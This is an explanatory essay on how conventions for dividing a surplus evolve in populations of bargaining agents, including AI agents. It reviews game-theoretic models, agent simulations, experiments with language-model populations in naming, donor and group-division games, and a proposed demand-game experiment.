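The resulting convention divides the whole surplus. Sellers earn 1/3, the same as their average in the mixed state, and buyers earn twice as much as before. Like the equal split, this convention can last indefinitely, and a market's starting point determines which of the two it reaches.

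Agents can base their demands on a visible label, just as they can on a role. Skyrms describes a model by Axtell, Epstein and Young in which agents can see one another's tags. In one possible outcome, agents with the same tag split equally, but one group always demands 2/3 from the other and gets it. A model's brand name could serve as a tag if other agents learned to treat models differently by brand.

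### Copying against retraining

Copying and best-reply retraining can lead the same population to different outcomes. Suppose 85% of agents demand 1/3, 10% demand 1/2 and 5% demand 2/3. Demanding 2/3 is the best reply at first and earns 0.57, but demanding 1/2 earns 0.48, also well above the average of 0.36. Under replicator dynamics, which model copying, both demands therefore become more common. By the fifth generation, 27% of agents demand 1/2 and 19% demand 2/3. Demanding 1/2 now earns the most, and the population moves to the equal split.

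If developers instead retrain 10% of the agents at a time, and every retrained agent adopts the best reply, no agent switches to demanding half. The best reply is 2/3 until fewer than half of the agents demand 1/3, and then alternates between 1/3 and 2/3. The population ends up close to the mixed state. Under copying, a demand that does well can grow even while another demand is the best reply.

Mutation can add to the problem. Suppose most agents demand half, but training errors make 10% of them demand 2/3. If a developer retrains each agent against a sample of five partners, about 8% of the samples contain at least two high demanders. The best reply to such a sample is 1/3, so some agents' errors lead others to demand too little. A developer who copied the agents with the highest average earnings across the population would choose those that demand half, which earn 0.45 on average. A larger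 training sample would also prevent most of these mistakes.

Best reply can also protect an unequal convention. Skyrms reports that in changing social networks, rational choice stabilises unequal classes and imitation destabilises them. An agent whose partners all demand 2/3 has no better reply than 1/3, but if it copies a richer agent from elsewhere in the network, it raises its demand and the convention starts to break down. In Skyrms's account, the network can then end up equal or divided into classes, depending on the details and timing. In simulated populations, copying seems even more likely to lead to equal splits when agents deal mainly with their neighbours.

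### Learning and copying at the same time

A company could let its agents learn on the job and then copy the reward functions that earned the most money. Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* studies a similar process. Pairs of agents play 50 rounds of a demand game in which each demands 2.5, 5 or 7.5 of 10 units. They learn by fictitious play, starting from random expectations. Selfish agents value only the units they receive. Fair-minded agents subtract a penalty, set here to a quarter of the gap between the two players' units. Selection then favours whichever type receives more units, regardless of what that type values.

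Torsell simulated 100,000 pairs of each kind and found these average totals:

| Agent | With a selfish partner | With a fair-minded partner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 228 | 223 |
| Fair-minded | 236 | 234 |

An equal split in every round would give each agent 250. The fair-minded type earns more whichever type it is paired with, so it takes over from any starting mixture that includes it. This holds for every process in which strategies that earn more always grow faster (a payoff-monotone process).

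Fair-minded agents had two advantages over selfish ones. Pairs of fair-minded agents reached an equilibrium after 2.8 rounds on average, compared with 6.1 for pairs of selfish agents, so they lost less in the early rounds. When a fair-minded agent met a selfish one, unequal splits usually favoured the fair-minded agent, because it was less willing to accept the low share. It got the larger share in 7.2% of these pairs and the smaller share in 2.1%.

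This means that designers can add a fairness term to the reward without necessarily making their agents lose money. However, the advantage nearly vanished when the unequal demands were 4 and 6. Torsell's population also contains no agents that always demand 7.5. Such agents might not benefit over 50 rounds, because their partners might learn too slowly. But over several hundred rounds, many partners would give in, and the agents would earn more from them than from an equal split.

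### Rare mistakes over the very long run

If agents keep making rare random mistakes, enough of them will eventually err at the same time to push a population out of the mixed state. Alexander and Skyrms explain that leaving the equal split takes much longer. They cite a proof by the economist Peyton Young that as mistakes become rarer, the share of time spent at the equal split approaches one. But they also show that this helps little in practice, because in a population of 10,000 stuck in the mixed state of 4 and 6 dimes, 1,334 agents that demand 6 would have to try 5 at the same time.

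### How well do these models fit the AI industry?

The replicator equation assumes so many independent agents that chance averages out. The AI industry may run millions of agents, but only a few developers train the leading models. Suppose six developers with equal market shares are in the mixed state, three demanding 1/3 and three demanding 2/3, and that copies of all models meet at random. If two of the high demanders switch to half, the equal split starts to spread. If each high demander had an independent 5% chance of switching in a given release cycle, at least two would switch in the same cycle about once in 138 cycles. Having few developers makes escape from a bad state far more plausible than in a population of 10,000, but it also makes any one market harder to predict.

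Abrupt version changes are a bigger problem for the theory, which assumes that populations change in small steps. Newer models can behave very differently from older ones, like the recent OpenAI models in Affonso's study that almost never cooperated. Suppose everyone demands half, and then a developer with 40% of the market releases a version that demands 2/3. At first the new version earns nothing, so copying would remove it, and its developer has good reason to withdraw it. But if the other developers retrain before that happens, their best reply is to demand 1/3, which earns 0.33, while demanding half would earn 0.30. The new version then earns 0.40, so its developer has a reason to keep it and the change can become permanent.

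Customers may also choose models for reasons unrelated to bargaining, such as price or coding ability. If those qualities are uncorrelated with a model's demands, selection still favours the demands that earn more, but only weakly. But if the best coding model demands 2/3, that demand can spread even if it earns less than others.

Customers who do care about bargaining may misjudge how well an agent bargains. In the mixed state, high and low demanders earn the same on average, but someone who looks only at completed deals will see the high demander getting twice as much. If customers kept switching to high demanders until they made up 80% of the population, the high demanders would earn 0.13 per meeting. Customers who mainly dislike failed negotiations would favour the agents that demand 1/3, and a third of the surplus would eventually go unclaimed.

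Letting agents opt out can make equal division more likely. In Wagner's model, two agents must both choose to cooperate before there is any surplus to divide, and an agent that stays out receives a fixed payoff instead. If that payoff is more than a third of the surplus but less than half, unequal division can't last, because agents that demand the smaller share would do better by staying out. Even with a smaller outside payoff, populations that cooperated reached the equal split more often than populations in the ordinary demand game did. However, some populations in Wagner's model never learn to cooperate, so they have no surplus to divide.

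## What have simulated populations of learning agents done?

Simulated populations that play demand games usually reach an equal split, but they don't always keep it. When agents can respond to their partners, a willingness to yield to greedy partners can spread while everyone still receives half. A few greedy agents can then disrupt the equal split for thousands of rounds. Populations of language models have settled on shared conventions in other games, but no published experiment seems to have studied such a population evolving while it plays a demand game.

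### Agents that take whatever is left

Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, simulated 100 agents that meet in random pairs and each demand a share of the surplus in multiples of 0.1. All but one of the strategies are fixed demands. An agent using the other, responsive strategy recognises its partner's strategy and takes what the partner leaves, or half if the partner is also responsive. If a pair demands less than the whole surplus, the two agents still split all of it in proportion to their demands, so surplus is wasted only when a pair demands too much.

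Earlier theory suggested that the equal split would persist here. The economist Tore Ellingsen had shown that the only stable populations are those in which more than half the agents always demand half and the rest are responsive. Every meeting in such a population ends in an equal split.

Dawid and Dermietzel added copying and errors. Under a rule called tournament selection, an agent occasionally looks at some of the others and copies the one with the highest average payoff. It then has a 1% chance of switching to a random strategy. A population with only fixed demands quickly settled on the equal split and stayed there. When the responsive strategy was also available, the equal split repeatedly broke down. In one run, where agents copied others with probability proportional to payoff, the equal split lasted until about period 25,000 and then disappeared for almost 10,000 periods.

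Responsive agents and agents that always demand half earn the same from each other, so chance alone can make responsive agents common. In this run, a few agents demanding 0.2 also helped them, because a responsive agent gets 0.8 from such a partner, while one that always demands half gets 0.71 under the sharing rule. Then a random error produces an agent that demands everything. It earns 1 from a responsive partner and nothing from one that demands half, so it does better than the equal split once more than half the population is responsive. Others copy it, the responsive agents vanish, and soon nearly every agent demands everything and gets nothing.

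Recovery can take several attempts. The population may pass through a mixture of compatible demands, such as 0.3 and 0.7, in which responsive agents do well again. The return of responsive agents allows greedy agents to return too. The cycle stops when the population happens to fill up with agents that always demand half.

How badly a population suffers depends on how agents copy. The table gives the average distance between demands and half, over 20 runs of 50,000 periods for each setting:

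| When agents reconsider | Copy the best of 5 | Best of 30 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together, every 50 periods | 0.219 | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| All together, every 5 periods | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.050 |
| Separately, every 50 periods on average | 0.156 | 0.169 | 0.083 |
| Separately, every 5 periods on average | 0.131 | 0.073 | 0.041 |

In the top row, the average payoff was 0.297 when agents saw five others and 0.46 when they saw all 100. Every deal is worth an average of 0.5 per agent, so about 41% of meetings failed in the first case and 8% in the second.

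Copying the best agent in the whole population caused more breakdowns, but much shorter ones. Two errors can start a breakdown if one produces a responsive agent, the other produces an agent with a low demand, and the two meet, so that the responsive agent earns slightly more than everyone else. The whole population then becomes responsive at once. Because agents copy so quickly, the population also moves quickly through the series of bad states that follows, until it settles on demands of half. Frequent updating helps a population leave a wasteful state, but if everyone reconsiders together after only five meetings, they can all end up copying one agent that had a lucky run.

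This result suggests a risk for AI agents that can identify a partner's strategy, for example by reading its code, and always accommodate it. The responsive strategy fails because it gives in to any demand, however large. An agent could instead claim the rest when a partner demands less than half, but never accept less than half itself. A partner who demanded everything would then get nothing. Dawid and Dermietzel didn't include such a strategy, but similar ones appeared in later simulations of repeated bargaining.

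### Tough openings in the repeated game

In *Tough Behavior in the Repeated Bargaining Game* (2015), Nguyen and Andreozzi let agents demand 2, 5 or 8 out of 10 over many rounds with the same partner. A strategy consists of an opening demand and a reply to each of the nine possible outcomes of the previous round, so there are 3¹⁰ (59,049) possible strategies. After each cycle of matches, some agents adopt new strategies and are more likely to choose those with higher payoffs, while others change theirs at random.

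The equal split held in one-round games. In repeated games, the populations also went through less efficient periods:

- Tough openers demand 8 in the opening round and then go back to 5. Two of them earn 0 in that round and 5 afterwards. In one such period, the most common strategy of this kind made up 23% of the population.
- Some agents insist on 8 while others learn to accept 2. Two insistent agents get nothing, and two yielding ones leave 6 unclaimed.
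- Both partners alternate between 8 and 5 in step, so they earn 0 and 5 in turn. In one period, 73% of agents used strategies that did this.

In *Society in simulation*, Nguyen (2019) followed such changes cycle by cycle. The 100 agents play matches of 500 rounds, and each round counts for 99% as much as the one before it. Each strategy is a finite-state machine, in which each state prescribes a demand and the partner's demand determines the next state. Random changes can add states, so strategies can become more complicated.

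One run of a million cycles included these periods:

| Cycles | What most agents did | Payoff compared with 5 in every round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 24,800 | Always demanded 5 | 100% |
| 25,900 to about 29,000 | Demanded 5, but would give way to 8 | 100% |
| About 30,000 to 31,900 | Some insisted on 8, others gave way | About 65% |
| 32,000 to 43,000 | Demanded 8 once, then 5 | 99% |
| 43,000 to 99,800 | Demanded 5, then 8 once, then 5 | 99% |
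| 225,500 to 270,400 | Always demanded 5 | 100% |

The early collapse began with a change in how agents would respond to a demand of 8. While all agents demanded 5, this response was never used and did not affect earnings, so it could change by chance. At cycle 25,100, an agent that always demanded 8 would have earned 228 against the typical strategy, compared with 497 from splitting equally. By cycle 25,900, it would have earned 700. At cycle 27,000, 15% of agents still had a strategy firm enough to keep such an agent out, but that strategy earned no more than the weak one and died out by chance. By cycle 30,000, 59% of the population demanded 8 in nearly every round.

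The tough openers ended this period because they could recognise one another. When two of them meet, both open with 8 and then demand 5. They never give in to an agent that always demands 8, and they take 8 from agents that yield. But they also keep out agents that always demand 5. Such an agent earns 5 over a whole match against a tough opener, while two tough openers earn 492 from each other. The wasted first round lowers the population's earnings by only 1%, but a single fair newcomer can't eliminate that loss.

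Patient agents lose little by using these openings. If each round counts for 99% as much as the one before, an agent that wastes the opening round loses 1% of the value of the match. At 90% it loses 10%, and at 50% it loses half. In one run at 90%, the equal split returned at cycle 319,900 and lasted until 711,900. In a run at 50%, the equal split never collapsed. Patience made it worthwhile for the Q-learners in Zheng and colleagues' ultimatum game to hold out for half, but here it also reduces what agents lose by being aggressive.

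Nguyen also tried strategies that choose demands with fixed probabilities. In some runs with very patient agents, the agents learned to alternate between demanding 8 and 2, averaging 5 each. Like identical copies of a language model, they needed some randomness before they could take different roles.

These simulations show how an equal split can fail, but they are weaker evidence of how often it does, because Nguyen interprets long runs one at a time and gives no averages across many runs. Nguyen and Andreozzi say their populations spent a lot of time at the equal split, while Nguyen finds that very patient agents spend very little time at a full equal split. In the run above, the two periods without any wasted rounds total about 75,000 of the million cycles. The two accounts would be closer if periods that waste only a round or two counted as equal splits.

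### How language models settle on a convention

The best-known experiment on conventions among language models uses a naming game, not a demand game. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly drew two agents at random from a population of 24 copies of a model. Each agent picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents saw their own last five meetings, and their prompt didn't mention a wider population.

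All four models agreed on a single letter, three of them by round 15. Populations of 200 agreed about as quickly. But agreeing on a letter is easier than bargaining, because matching is always the right choice and no letter favours one player over the other.

The populations also developed preferences that individual agents didn't start with. When Llama 3.1 could choose only Q or M, new agents picked M 50.8% of the time, which isn't significantly different from half. After a match they almost always kept their letter, and after a mismatch they almost always switched. By the third meeting they picked M 56.3% of the time, because they reacted differently to equivalent histories. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45% of the time. Each success with M then made further successes more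 likely.

A population of bargaining agents could form a convention by a similar process, and tests of single agents wouldn't reveal it. But switching after a failure would work less well. If a demand of 1/2 fails against a demand of 2/3 and each agent copies the other, they exchange demands and the high demand stays in the population.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a letter the population had rejected. The share of these agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% for Llama 3, or one agent in a population of 48, to 67% for Llama 2. Experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25%. In a three-demand game, a large enough group that always demanded 2/3 would lead the others to demand 1/3, creating a lasting mix of demands rather than a new consensus.

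Committed agents can also support fair division. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) added fixed, fair agents to simulated populations playing an ultimatum game. Agents that refused low offers increased fairness more than agents that made fair offers. In about 88% of the scenarios, the population was mutually fair nearly all the time. The added agents were simple programs, and those that refused low offers could see each offer before responding.

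Population size also affects which convention a group settles on. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how models respond to every possible memory in a two-word naming game, then used the responses to simulate much larger groups. For one pair of words, GPT-4o populations settled on the favoured word in 63% of runs at the smallest size shown and in every run at the largest. The size at which one word was certain to win ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A test with a few dozen bargaining agents could therefore suggest that several conventions are possible when a large market would always reach the same one.

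Critics have argued that such results may reflect what models read about these experiments in training. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the naming-game researchers accept that this is an important problem but deny that it explains their main findings. Familiarity with the game could plausibly help models agree, but it less obviously explains why they increasingly prefer M over Q. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audited studies of language-model societies more broadly and found that reported group effects often disappeared or reversed under stricter controls, such as not letting agents know what the experiment was testing.

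### Copying successful language models

A naming game with a fixed set of agents has no selection. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) adds selection to a donor game, which, like the naming game, isn't a demand game. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, half of them choose how much to give to a partner, who receives twice that amount. Agents never meet the same partner twice, but they see how each partner treated others. The six richest agents survive, and six new ones write their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. This continues for ten generations.

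Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative in the three runs that started with average donations of 50% to 54%, but not in the two that started at 44% and 47%. GPT-4o's average resources fell slightly in every run, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's rose and then fell sharply in some runs.

Claude did better when agents could spend resources to reduce a partner's, and it used this option in 0.06% of encounters. Gemini used it in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

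Small differences at the start could matter in a demand game too, but generosity would have different effects. Each unit given in the donor game creates another unit, whereas what a player gives up by demanding less in a demand game can go unclaimed.

Selection might not explain all of Claude's improvement. Its new agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, so the rewriting step may itself have favoured generosity. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, included a control for this kind of effect. They gave 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents arithmetic problems and replaced bankrupt agents with new ones that had rewritten copies of successful agents' prompts. When wrong answers cost money, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. When only the length of the output cost money, accuracy fell to 10%. In the control, which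 removed and copied agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That rise wasn't statistically significant, but it is large enough to show why studies of evolving populations need such a control.

Copying also reduced variety quickly. In eight of the ten runs that charged agents for output, every agent at the end descended from a single founder. A bargaining population could lose its fair agents in the same way, before conditions that would favour them arose.

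### Dividing points in a group

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) uses a task closer to a division game. Eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then tested the agents on single decisions in which they could also keep points for themselves.

Agents that saw only the group names typically gave their own group about 2 points more. Seeing the record of earlier rounds widened this gap by roughly another 3.5 to 8 points for 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. Tests with invented records showed that the agents were following what they had seen. Favouritism fell to nearly zero when the record showed equal treatment, and reversed when it showed an agent's own group favouring the other side.

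GPT-6 Astra divided the points equally in 590 of 592 replies during live play, but it too responded strongly to an invented record of favouritism. A model that starts fair customs among its own copies could therefore still adopt an unfair one elsewhere.

This is consistent with Axtell, Epstein and Young's model of tagged agents. *Persistence of discrimination* (2017) reports that unequal customs appear in that model when agents remember their meetings with each tag separately. In Chen's game, however, no division can fail, and successful agents don't spread.

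*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) tested 300 pairs of language-model agents in a repeated ultimatum game and found an average offer of 41 out of 100 in a single-round comparison. Even with this many pairs, the experiment doesn't show which strategies would take over if owners copied the best earners, because it included no copying. Affonso had many models play a demand game against one another, also without copying.

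### The missing experiment

A suitable experiment could use 60 agents that share one language model but have different bargaining strategies in their prompts. In each meeting, two agents would divide 60 tokens by demanding 20, 30 or 40. Some runs would start with 20 agents making each demand. Others would start with 24 agents demanding 20, six demanding 30 and 30 demanding 40. Under the replicator dynamics, the even mixture leads to the equal split and the uneven one leads to a wasteful mixed state, so comparing the runs would test whether language models follow the theory.

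Agents would meet at random and see only their own recent meetings. Separate runs could then change one feature at a time, for example by revealing the partner's strategy, letting copies meet more often, or making some agents permanent buyers and others permanent sellers. Runs with several models would show whether the results depend on all agents being copies of one system.

After every 20 meetings, the experimenter would replace the six poorest agents with rewritten copies of the richest agents' prompts. Control runs would remove and copy agents at random, because a model rewriting bargaining prompts might make them fairer regardless of which agents are copied. Limiting how many competitors each owner can see would test Dawid and Dermietzel's finding about copying. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) offers another method, in which each agent has an attitude, such as aggressive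 or cooperative, and draws a strategy of that type for each match, so selection acts on attitudes. An attitude that dies out there can't return, so a demand-game version would need occasional random changes in attitude.

The experiment should report efficiency, inequality within pairs, and how often demands total more or less than 60. It should also regularly test copies of the agents against an agent that always demands 40. In Nguyen's run, earnings stayed perfect for about 4,000 cycles after the population had become easy to exploit, and only a test like this would have revealed the weakness.

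Many runs would be necessary. If 28% of populations ended in the mixed state, as in Wagner's simulations from random starting points, the chance of never seeing it would be about 19% in five runs and 4% in ten. A run of Vallinder and Hughes's experiment cost at most $10.21, so even a much larger design should be affordable.
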